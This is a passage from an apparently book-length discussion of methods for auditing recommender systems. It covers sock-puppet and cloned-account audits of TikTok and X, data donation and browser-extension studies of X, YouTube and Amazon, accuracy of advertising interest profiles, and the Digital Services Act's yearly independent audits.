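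The researchers tested whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular and TikTok promotes popular videos. They built 48 models of what the feeds would have looked like if recommendations had followed public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The real skew was larger than these models predicted. On the combined measure that favoured Republican videos most, their lead would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

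However, TikTok also records how long people watch each video and does not publish that figure. If Republican videos hold viewers longer, a system that optimizes only for watch time could produce the same skew without any political purpose. The training may also have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators, so the two groups of accounts may have appeared to prefer different kinds of video as well as different parties. The accounts were also only a week old, and after training they gave TikTok little further evidence of their preferences. The share of political videos jumped after training and then declined.

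The researchers became more cautious about cause as the work went on. Their preprint, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, describes a Republican "bias" in the algorithm. The version in *Nature* calls it a "skew" and says the data cannot identify the mechanism. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, published by Springer Nature Communities, adds that the findings do not show that TikTok skewed the feed deliberately. The audit is good evidence that new accounts with these histories received unequal feeds, but it does not establish why.

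### Cloned accounts

Two accounts running the same script still diverge, because each one reacts to a different series of videos. Kaplan and colleagues dealt with this by copying one account's history into others. They recorded the data the TikTok app sent to the company's servers while an account watched and skipped videos. They then sent equivalent data on behalf of new accounts that had never played the videos.

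To check the method, the researchers cloned an account with an interest in cooking four times and looked at the next 200 videos in each feed. The clones' feeds had far more cooking videos than those of three blank accounts, and the researchers found no statistical difference between the clones and the original. Because clones share the same history, a lasting difference between their feeds should come from how each account is used after cloning.

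The experiment tested how much control users have over their feed. For each of three topics, the researchers had an account search for the topic and watch 25 results. The account then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Its clones received new instructions for the next 200 videos. In an initial trial on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an untrained account.

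"Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the 15 main runs and about equally well in the other five. But users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to find the button, so many may not know it exists.

Some of the clones then went back to watching videos on the topic. The researchers counted a "relapse" when one of these clones received significantly more of those videos than its twin, which was still rejecting them.

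| Topic | On-topic videos in the first 200, trained account | Same, untrained account | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 | 17 | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 76 | 3 | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 89 | 3 | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

An explicit rejection therefore lasted longer than a silent one, though it did not always last. The accounts never developed a new interest that might have displaced the old one, whereas a real person's account probably would. Five runs per topic are also too few to rank the topics with confidence. Cloning comes close to running the same booking twice with one detail changed, but it is fragile because it depends on the app's undocumented internal messages, which TikTok could change in an update.

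### Accounts run by AI agents

Morosini and colleagues kept the behaviour rule constant and let the accounts' histories differ. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o choosing each action. They wrote 14 personas from US census figures and a Pew Research Center classification of voters, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Twenty displayed the persona's own details, and three other groups of 20 displayed a different age, gender or location. The model's instructions did not change with the displayed details, so an account with a listed age of 55 could still behave like a 25-year-old.

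For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts divided their time between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The researchers then calculated:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and were 39.2% more common in For You, so they made up about 5.4% of it. Political posts rose from 38.0% to about 43%, which is a smaller relative increase than for toxic posts but a larger absolute one. Right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common in For You, while left-leaning posts did not change significantly. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures combine the effects of the ranking and the wider pool of posts.

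Changing the displayed age, gender or location increased a type of content for some personas and reduced it for others, so the averages showed little effect. Of 18 average effects, two passed the usual 5% test for significance, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects passed, where chance alone would produce about 13, and joint tests found a response for all six kinds of content.

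Morosini and colleagues treat these persona-level results as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. A commercial auditor should still take note of them, because a travel site that steered only one type of customer towards expensive hotels could pass a test that averaged over all types.

The design depends more on consistent behaviour than on realistic behaviour. If GPT-4o plays a conservative pensioner badly, it does so in all 80 accounts, and most of the error cancels out when the researchers compare the accounts with each other. The error does not cancel out in the amplification figures, because if the model liked angry posts more than people do, X would recommend more of them. X also does not ask for a user's gender, so the accounts could only hint at it through a display name. Finding no gender effect might therefore mean that X ignores gender or that it did not infer it.

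### When the party under test gains from the bias

These audits measured unequal treatment, but not whether the vendor gained from it. It is not obvious that TikTok earns more from a Republican video than from a Democratic one, or X from a toxic post than from a pleasant one. An older form of the method, in which people play the invented customers, is more useful for a case with a clear financial motive.

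In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors pose as clients and present different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Many advisers live on the fees their customers generate, according to Schoar's account of the work. Some portfolios reflected habits that suited the advisers financially, such as chasing whatever had recently gone up. Others went against the advisers' interests, such as one made up of very cheap index funds, which follow the market.

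The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio of index funds. A disinterested adviser would have discouraged chasing returns and left the index funds largely alone.

The researchers could see the bias because they knew in advance which advice was better for clients and which paid advisers more. Standard finance favours low fees and diversification for almost any client, so the auditors did not need real preferences. Using several portfolios also helped to separate self-interest from incompetence, because merely incompetent advisers should have made some mistakes that reduced their own income, such as talking clients out of expensive funds they ought to keep. The study cannot show whether the advisers sincerely believed in the funds they sold, but excess gain does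 not depend on their beliefs.

Researchers have already audited Amazon's recommendations for bias towards the company's own brands, which it sells alongside those of its competitors. In *When the Umpire Is Also a Player*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) compared the sponsored recommendations on Amazon's product pages with the ordinary "related items" and found that the sponsored ones were significantly more biased towards Amazon's brands. The researchers could identify Amazon's own products by brand name and use the ordinary recommendations as a ready-made comparison.

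However, they had no equivalent of the cheap index fund, so the greater exposure does not establish regret. Amazon also produces the ordinary recommendations, which could share some of the bias. An auditor could get closer to measuring regret by looking for cases where Amazon's own product is plainly worse, such as an identical item at a higher price.

### How these audits go wrong

Small choices in the script can decide the result. Chandio and colleagues trained accounts on 32 YouTube videos, then played one more video, the "seed", and followed the recommendations from there. Both the training videos and the seed could be obscure or popular. Switching the training videos changed the average popularity of the recommendations by 0.8 or 1.8 million views, depending on the seed. Switching the seed changed it more, by 1.5 or 2.9 million.

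This may help explain why audits of YouTube contradict one another. Chandio and colleagues discuss two audits that disagreed about whether its recommendations lean left or right. One was by the team that later audited TikTok, and the other was an earlier paper by Haroon and colleagues. The two differed in how they tracked each account's history, how much of each video they played and which seeds they used. Auditors can protect themselves by repeating the test with different final items and publishing the full script.

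Chandio and colleagues also report that watching 10% of a video had the same effect as watching all of it. Watching less would save auditors a great deal of computing time, but the evidence is weak. They had only four sets of recommendations for each viewing time, and their comparison of 50% with 25% is compatible with anything from a drop of 3.5 million views to a rise of 1.5 million. The finding may also not apply to TikTok, because Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that viewing time is one of the strongest influences on its feed.

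Unrealistic settings cause similar problems. *Auditing the audits* tested the method on a simulated platform resembling Twitter and examined how the number of friends and the length of a session affect an audit's results. It concludes that auditors need realistic values for both. Audits also need enough accounts. According to Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025), TikTok dismissed tests by the campaign group Global Witness around elections in Romania, Poland and Germany, partly because each had used only three to nine accounts. The complaint is self-interested but partly fair, because a handful of accounts can reveal a very large skew but cannot measure it reliably.

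Platforms also look for fake accounts and close them. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 244 of their 567 runs, partly because of suspensions and technical failures, and had to stop when TikTok stepped up its detection after 11 November. Such losses distort a comparison if one group loses more runs than the other, so the researchers paired accounts with opposite training and counted only as many recommendations from each as the shorter run had produced. Avoiding detection can also make the accounts less realistic, since few people watch exactly ten videos an hour for six days. A company that recognised test accounts could also leave them running and show them a cleaner feed, which would be harder to notice than a suspension.

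Fake accounts and automated collection often break a platform's terms of service. Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic and rely on a US court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, as permission to break such terms for research. Lawyers at the University of California reviewed the YouTube audit by Haroon and colleagues and cited legal precedent in its favour. But *Sandvig* concerned a criminal law on computer access, so it does not stop a platform from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract.

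### What an invented user wants

The main limit of a sock-puppet audit is that an invented user has only the preferences its script gives it, and better scripts or more phones would not change this. A person might behave like the TikTok account that rejected cooking videos and then began to watch them again. If she had changed her mind, the returning videos served her well, but if she was trying to break a habit, they did not match what she wanted. The account's behaviour is the same in both cases, and a sock puppet has no wishes of its own that could settle which one applies.

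An auditor can decide in advance what an invented user wants. For example, she can specify a traveller who would accept a plain room to save €40 a night, let a travel site infer his preferences from his searches, and calculate his regret for every hotel it puts first, meaning how much worse that hotel suits him than the best one available. If the site steers him towards expensive hotels, she has shown that it would misjudge the preferences of someone like him. But she chose the €40 figure herself, so she needs records from real customers to find out how many of them are like him. Invented users with fixed preferences are also useful for testing personal AI agents, which can ask questions and be told what the user wants.

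## Collecting data from real users

Real customers' records could show how many travellers would take the plain room to save €40. Researchers can ask people to download the data a company holds about them and share a copy, or to install a browser extension or app that records what the service shows them.

### Downloaded files and browser extensions

People in the European Union have a right to these files under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which regulators interpret to include the company's inferences about them. Article 20 entitles them to receive data in a machine-readable format, which is more useful to researchers, but it covers only data they provided, including by using the service. An inference such as "prefers business class" falls under Article 15 but not Article 20, so a standard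 download may omit it. Passing the file to researchers is a separate step that normally relies on the donor's consent.

The data file a user downloads from a service can cover months or years and include activity on her phone. It usually lists what she watched or bought but includes little about what else the service offered her. A browser extension can also record the items she scrolled past, along with their prices and positions, and it can change the page for an experiment. However, it normally works only on a computer and records only what happens after installation, apart from any history the browser or account already holds.

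### From invitation to usable record

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) used a browser extension to study Amazon shoppers. They recruited American adults through Facebook advertisements and used a first survey to check eligibility and obtain consent. Participants had to shop mainly on a computer, use the Chrome browser and buy from Amazon at least two or three times a month. Each participant received a $15 gift card after the opening tasks and another after eight weeks.

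Their extension, Webmunk, removed card details and delivery addresses before storing anything. On competing sites such as Walmart's, it kept only the page address. Downloaded files need similar treatment. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) describes a tool that lets TikTok users anonymise and edit their files before sending them. This protects donors, but they may delete the data that matters most to the audit, such as a week of late-night viewing. The tool could at least record how much each donor removed.

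Researchers then have to check what is missing. TikTok's files identify videos only by number, so researchers have to look up the descriptions, and by then some videos are gone. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used 347 donated histories containing 4.9 million different videos, of which 4.1 million (84%) had descriptions available. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports a recovery rate of about 70% per history. The missing videos are not a random sample, because their makers or TikTok had deleted them or made them private. An audit of harmful videos could therefore miss many of the worst ones. To find gaps in the file itself, a researcher can use an extension to record a few days of activity and compare that record with the file.

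The last step is to link the record to a survey. The record shows what the service gave users, but researchers have to ask them whether they wanted it.

### Asking X users about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this link post by post in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, through an online platform for paid tasks. All were American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

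A Chrome extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. This ranking predicts actions such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post. The extension covered the screen while it worked, so participants did not see the posts in advance. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each participant followed. They left out advertisements and mixed the two sets in random order.

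For every post, participants said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent. They also judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was and how the post made them feel. If a post was political, they rated its leaning, its hostility towards the other side and its effect on their view of each side.

The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings vary from post to post. The figures below compare Twitter's ranking with the chronological feed.

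| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see posts like this | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |

Twitter's ranking therefore matched people's stated wishes slightly better than no ranking, but the political posts it chose matched them worse. Those posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 SD. Reading them left people with a worse view of their opponents (−0.17 SD) and a slightly better view of their own side (+0.08 SD). The researchers preregistered all 26 outcomes, and the significant results held after a correction for the number of tests.

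The sock-puppet audit of X by Morosini and colleagues also found that the ranking amplified toxic posts, but because its users were invented, it could not measure whether real users wanted those posts. Milli and colleagues come closest to measuring how a recommender system misreads its users, because they asked real users about the posts the system had chosen for them.

The researchers still did not measure regret, because a chronological feed is a convenient alternative, not the best one available. They came a little closer by ranking each user's roughly 20 posts by that user's own answers and keeping the top ten. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's, mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. An auditor looking for misreadings should not count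 that result as an error if it is what the user wants, though someone worried about polarisation might dislike it. Twitter could also choose from far more than 20 posts, so we can learn little from the experiment about the best feed it could have built.

There is even less evidence about the vendor's gain. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's internal A/B tests, which found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed. That probably raises Twitter's advertising income, but the tests covered the feed as a whole, and nobody outside the company knows how much Twitter earned from unwanted political posts. Excess gain can't be calculated from the study, which shows only that the feed misjudged users' preferences for one kind of post and that Twitter plausibly gained from the overall ranking.

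Its survey question also doesn't fully measure considered preferences. Participants rated posts one at a time rather than choosing between complete feeds, and nobody told them how Twitter made money from each post. Rating 20 posts in a row may have tired them, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), offers a possible explanation for the error. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked about their personal values, such as tradition, caring and independence. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. They then compared each person's ranking of 19 values with two other rankings, one based on how often the followed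 accounts expressed each value and one based on how strongly X's "For You" feed promoted it. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.302), but the values that X promoted were slightly opposed to them (−0.150). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

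People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies matched poorly, and Democrats' replies were slightly at odds with their values. People often reply to posts that annoy them. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system like this could treat an angry reply as a sign that the person wants more such posts. Epstein and colleagues present this as a theory that still needs a causal test, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people. People's values also don't fully predict what they want to read, since someone who cares about nature may still want news about oil prices.

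### Whether corrections work

Users who notice that a system has misread their preferences can try to correct it. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a 2022 report by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, examined whether YouTube acts on such corrections. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers, whose browsers supplied data on about 568 million videos.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes the experiment, in which an extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned people to groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In a control group, the button sent nothing. Because people in every group rejected videos they disliked, any difference in later recommendations between the control group and the others should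 come from the signal.

Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each pairing a rejected video with a later recommendation. They counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

These percentages come from pairs that an early version of Mozilla's model had selected for checking, so they are better for comparing the buttons than for estimating what a typical user sees. Across all recommendations to the control group, the model estimated that only about 2.3% were bad. "Don't recommend channel" was more effective at blocking the rejected channel itself than the 43% suggests. Videos from that channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%. The remaining bad recommendations came mostly from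 similar channels that the user had not rejected.

On TikTok, "Not Interested" had a much stronger effect for the cloned accounts run by Kaplan and colleagues. But those accounts marked every cooking video they were shown, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they chose, so the results don't show that TikTok responds more to feedback than YouTube does. A volunteer might also reject a video because of its presenter rather than its subject, in which case recommending another video on that subject wouldn't be a mistake.

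Mozilla's experiment supports the finding that YouTube's buttons had weak effects, but it cannot show whether the cause was commercial preference or poor design. It therefore does not establish Mozilla's broader conclusion that YouTube is not very interested in what its users want. Mozilla was also campaigning for better controls, and its page includes a petition for readers to sign.

The design of the button also affected how many corrections people sent. People who saw Mozilla's one-click button sent about 80 corrections per 1,000 videos, while people who had only YouTube's menus sent 37. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active users made it too uncertain. Without them, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. A company that makes corrections harder to send therefore collects less evidence of its own errors.

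### How much of a feed is personal

Donated TikTok histories help show how much a feed depends on the individual. Vombatkere and colleagues examined the first 1,000 recommendations for each of the 220 donors who had at least that many. They labelled a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked among the previous 50.

Some matches happen by chance, because many unrelated videos use the same hashtags. The researchers estimated how many by shuffling videos between users, and about 20% of the shuffled videos met a condition. For five automated accounts that watched, skipped and liked at random, the average was 31%. For real users, it was a little over 50%, and subtracting the 20% expected by chance leaves about 30%. The researchers concluded that TikTok personalised between 30% and 50% of the videos.

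They also report that liking and following affect personalisation most. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. But this comparison is partly circular, because three of the seven conditions count earlier likes or follows. Someone who likes many videos will have more videos labelled as personalised even if TikTok ignores those likes. The experiments with controlled accounts give better evidence of causation.

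A highly personalised feed can also be wrong, for example if a system used Ana's old receipts to fill every search with business-class fares. The method can help an auditor find which past behaviour a system relies on, but not whether that behaviour reflected what the user wanted.

### Amazon's own products

The commercial motive for favouring some results is clearer in shopping than in a video feed. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used Webmunk to record 3,019 searches by 184 frequent Amazon shoppers, which returned 228,281 results. Amazon's own brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. Amazon's brands also tended to be cheaper and to have more reviews, so some of that lead may have been justified. After the researchers allowed for price, ratings, delivery and other visible features, the lead was 3.8 places. A paid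 advertisement raised a product by 6.6 places.

A lead that remains after such adjustments may still be deserved. Waldfogel (2024) points out that a platform's own products may have important features that researchers cannot observe, so this kind of comparison may not be convincing evidence of bias. Amazon knows how often people click on, buy and return each product, but the shopper panel did not have those figures for the market as a whole.

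In a 2025 experiment, Farronato and colleagues studied how hiding Amazon's brands affected shoppers. Webmunk hid those brands from one group, hid an equal number of random products from another and changed nothing for a third group. Participants then chose products such as batteries, socks and toilet paper for a wishlist. To encourage careful choices, the researchers bought one wishlist item for one in three of those who finished and gave them the rest of a $50 allowance as a gift card.

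People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. They did not search harder, and they later rated the products they received about as highly as the other groups did. This suggests that shoppers could easily replace Amazon's brands with others.

The researchers then built a model of demand to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what products are worth to buyers and what they pay. Removing Amazon's brands in the model reduced consumer surplus by 5.5%, mostly because shoppers had less choice. The researchers also simulated moving the brands down to the positions that their visible features or average appeal would justify, which is a more relevant test for an audit. Consumer surplus again fell, but only slightly, because some shoppers particularly liked the brands and benefited from finding them near the top.

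So a ranking can favour the vendor without making its users worse off on average. An auditor relying on the 2023 rankings would have suspected a misreading, but the 2025 estimates suggest that correcting it would not have helped shoppers overall in these product categories.

The study does not clear Amazon completely. Shoppers who don't like its brands could be worse off even if the average shopper is not, and in surveys participants valued an Amazon product at $1.75 less, on average, than a comparable $25 product from another brand. The model infers value mostly from choices and assumes a particular sensitivity to price. It also leaves out long-run effects, such as competitors giving up. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, and the paper states that the research was finished before then.

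### Showing people their advertising profiles

An auditor can check a preference model more directly when the company displays part of it. Some advertising platforms have a settings page that lists the interests they have inferred for each user. Researchers can collect the list and ask the user whether it is right.

*Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) used a browser extension to collect the profiles that Google, Facebook and two data brokers (companies that sell information about consumers) held on 220 people in Pakistan and the United States. The extension then showed each person 20 interests chosen at random from three of the four sources. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of those they saw.

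In *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players*, Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2024) had 154 people from 25 countries rate 45,310 interests from one to five stars. For comparison, they made a simple list of 25 topics for each person based on the websites that person had visited most in the previous two months.

| Source of the profile | Typical number of interests per person | Rated 4 or 5 stars | Rated 1 or 2 stars |
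|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 317 | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| Twitter | 230 | 36.7% | 48.4% |
| LinkedIn | 67 | 42.0% | 37.9% |
| Google | 43 | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Simple list from browsing | 25 | 46.7% | 34.2% |

The short list did better than all four companies' profiles. Facebook's long profiles may contain more correct interests in total, but an agent that acted on a randomly chosen interest from them would be wrong more than half the time.

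Surveys about taste point to similar errors. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020) reports that Facebook had linked 81% of respondents to rock music. It also reports that Facebook's profiles overstated interest in rock, electronic music and hip-hop, and understated interest in world music, compared with what respondents said.

People can be more forgiving when they judge a profile as a whole. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), one participant noticed a few mistakes in Google's list but still found it "a lot more accurate than I expected". An auditor should therefore ask about each entry separately.

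These studies measure how accurate the guesses are, but not who benefits from the errors. A platform that sells access to audiences has some reason to list too many interests for a user, because each one adds the user to another audience it can sell. But advertisers may pay less if the labels are often wrong. In the study by Caravaca and colleagues, Google guessed home ownership correctly for 77 of 116 people. To tell whether the 39 errors favoured Google, an auditor would have to know how many of them labelled renters as homeowners, and whether advertisers pay more to reach homeowners.

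The displayed profile may also differ from the one the company uses. Caravaca and colleagues collected 1,477 ads that advertisers had targeted by interest, and concluded that platforms can tell which of a user's listed interests are more relevant but do not reveal this. A listed interest that looks seriously wrong could therefore have almost no influence on the ads.

An entry can't always be traced through the user's own records either. In the study by Bashir and colleagues, recent browsing could account for less than 9% of the typical person's interests on Facebook and the two brokers' lists. For Google, browsing and search history together could account for 45%. The rest may come from older behaviour, other devices or purchased data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, names the accuracy of inferences as a concern about recommender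 systems in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

### Who donates

Reported donation rates depend heavily on who is counted. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss experiment on donating data for civic AI, reports a rate of 91.7%, or 188 of the 205 people in the final analysis. But 291 people started the survey, and the known donors are 65% of that group. Neither figure includes people who ignored the invitation.

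The 2025 Amazon experiment shows how many people can drop out of a longer study. More than 14,000 people started the first survey, 2,779 qualified and consented, and 2,063 installed the extension. Only 903 completed all eight weeks, about 6% of those who started and 32.5% of those who consented. The share of women rose from 76% at consent to 81% at the end, and a third of those who completed the shopping tasks had a graduate degree.

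Dropout also varies between services. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study of four platforms in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. A difference between donated TikTok and YouTube feeds may therefore partly reflect differences in who donated.

Weighting can correct some of the differences between a study's participants and a service's users. In the Twitter study, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. A researcher can count each young participant as 33 ÷ 53 = 0.62 of a person and each older one as 67 ÷ 47 = 1.43. If, hypothetically, the ranking lowered satisfaction with political posts by 0.30 SD among young participants and 0.10 SD among older ones, the average fall would be 0.21 SD before weighting and 0.17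 SD after. The same method works for gender, education or party if reliable figures exist for the service's users.

Weighting assumes that donors resemble non-donors of the same age, sex and so on. If people who distrust a company refuse to install an extension, and the company also serves them worse, weighting by age will not reveal the worse service. Weighting also cannot represent groups missing from the sample. Only 52% of respondents to the Amazon survey shopped mainly on a computer, so the experiment excluded nearly half of them. Giving more weight to computer users would not show what Amazon's phone app does.

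Comparisons within the sample are more reliable. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same people, and Mozilla and the Amazon researchers assigned their groups at random. These comparisons are fair even if the volunteers are unusual, but the effects may be larger or smaller among other users.

### What the record leaves out

Weighting participants cannot make up for fields that are missing from everyone's file. Companies choose what their downloads contain, and the names, detail and completeness of the fields vary between platforms and change over time. A donation tool can stop working when a company renames a column. Common standards would help. In September 2026, a British expert taskforce recommended strengthening and standardising data donation (Gardener, 2026, *Final report*).

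Ana can agree to donate her mailbox, but her colleagues and friends never agreed to let researchers read what they wrote to her. The GDPR limits the rights in Articles 15 and 20 where a copy would harm the rights of others. Milli and colleagues avoided much of the problem by collecting only public posts. A tool on Ana's own computer could extract the airline, fare and date from each receipt and discard everything else. But if only an email from her manager shows that her employer paid for business class, the tool would discard the evidence that the agent had misread her preferences. Researchers could ask her about the trip instead. Donated conversations with AI assistants raise the same problem because people often paste in messages from others.

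Donors also cannot supply data they never received, such as the options a system rejected in advance and the commission on each one. Even an auditor with an extension on Ana's computer needs the company's logs to see this data.

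## The yearly audits the Digital Services Act requires

Some auditors already have a legal right to see such data. The yearly audits under Article 37 of the DSA cover very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). The European Commission currently designates 28 services as VLOPs or VLOSEs, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the DSA and keeps any promises it made under the DSA's codes of conduct, such as the one on hate speech.

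### Hiring an auditor

The company that pays for the audit also chooses the audit firm, but Article 37 limits this relationship. The firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

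The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company itself to check that the firm is independent, for example by looking through past contracts between them. Advising on DSA compliance, building relevant software and moderating content all count as other services, but auditing the company's annual accounts does not, so one firm can do both audits. Several firms can also share an audit. Each must be independent, but they can pool their expertise, so an accountancy firm can bring in specialists in algorithms.

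These rules stop a company from paying a bonus for a good result, but an audit firm still has an interest in winning next year's contract.

### From documents to tests

Before the audit begins, the company must describe the procedures it uses to check its own compliance (its internal controls) and the benchmarks it measures itself against. It must also explain the relevant algorithms and how they interact. The auditors can then ask for any data they need for the audit, including personal data, and for access to test environments, staff and premises. They could also ask for the commission on each of Ana's flights if it were relevant to one of the audited duties.

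The auditors then estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about each duty. This risk depends on how prone the service is to breaking the rule, how likely the company's controls are to miss a breach, and how likely the auditors are to overlook wrong information from the company. The higher the risk, the more evidence they need.

For every duty, auditors test the company's controls and analyse evidence such as documents and system logs. They have to test an algorithm directly only if they reasonably doubt the company's information or decide that their method requires it. In its rules, the European Commission suggests recalculating the company's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, or scraping data from the live service. On a personalised service, samples should cover the different groups of users that personalisation creates. With their access to the company's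 systems, auditors could also run a sock-puppet audit inside its test environment.

The company has a lot of influence over what counts as passing, because the auditors must base their criteria on its benchmarks. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditors consider poor, they can still give a positive conclusion and add comments about the benchmark.

The auditors also set a tolerance for error. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes the one used by its auditor, the accountancy firm EY. EY treated a duty as unmet if the relevant control had worked for less than 95% of the period, if the error rate was above 5%, or if an error was serious for some other reason. This tolerance is sensible for missing labels but poorly suited to an agent that misreads what its principals want in a vendor's favour. If an agent steered 4% of its principals into overpaying by €300 each,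 the average loss across all principals would be €12. The error rate would still be within the limit, so the auditors would have to object to the kind of error rather than its frequency.

### Three opinions and a reply

For each duty, the auditors reach a conclusion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They need a high but not absolute level of confidence, and must explain why if they cannot reach that level. They also give an overall opinion on the service, which is negative if any duty received a negative conclusion.

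Google objects to this last rule. EY checked 352 duties across five Google services and found that the company had met 331 of them, or 94%, but gave all five services a negative overall opinion. One of the negative conclusions concerned Google Shopping, which had not provided a summary of its policy on product ratings. Google's objection is reasonable. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative than the overall opinion, which is negative whether a service omits a summary or fails to assess a serious risk.

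Auditors also make recommendations, and the company has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out how it will follow each one or justifies not doing so. It must publish this report and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information. Google reported that it had already fixed 18 of its 21 negative findings.

### What the audits leave out

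Two of the audited duties deal specifically with recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some count more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ordering items, it must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires VLOPs and VLOSEs to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, such as a chronological feed. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

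Auditors can check both duties without finding out whether the preference model describes any user's preferences correctly. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 published audits, some of them by KPMG. It reports that platforms now disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, but that many give "insufficient detail regarding how various parameters are weighted and prioritized within the system". A platform could address this criticism by explaining the weighting better, without changing its recommendations.

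Suppose Ana books through a designated travel platform. Its terms accurately state that its rankings give the most weight to past purchases, followed by price and location, and she can switch to a list sorted by price. The platform could receive positive conclusions under both articles even if it treats four business-class tickets as evidence of her taste when someone else paid for them. The auditors would have no reason to ask her about that.

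The two duties do help in other ways. A platform that gave commission a large weight in its ranking and left this out of its terms would break Article 27, and auditors with access to the system could find out. Outsiders can also use the version without profiling as a comparison, much as researchers used chronological feeds in the studies of X.

Other duties relate more directly to the fault. Article 25, for example, bans platform designs that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to KPMG, auditors gave one platform a negative conclusion under this article in the 2025 reports because of its endless scrolling and time-limited offers.

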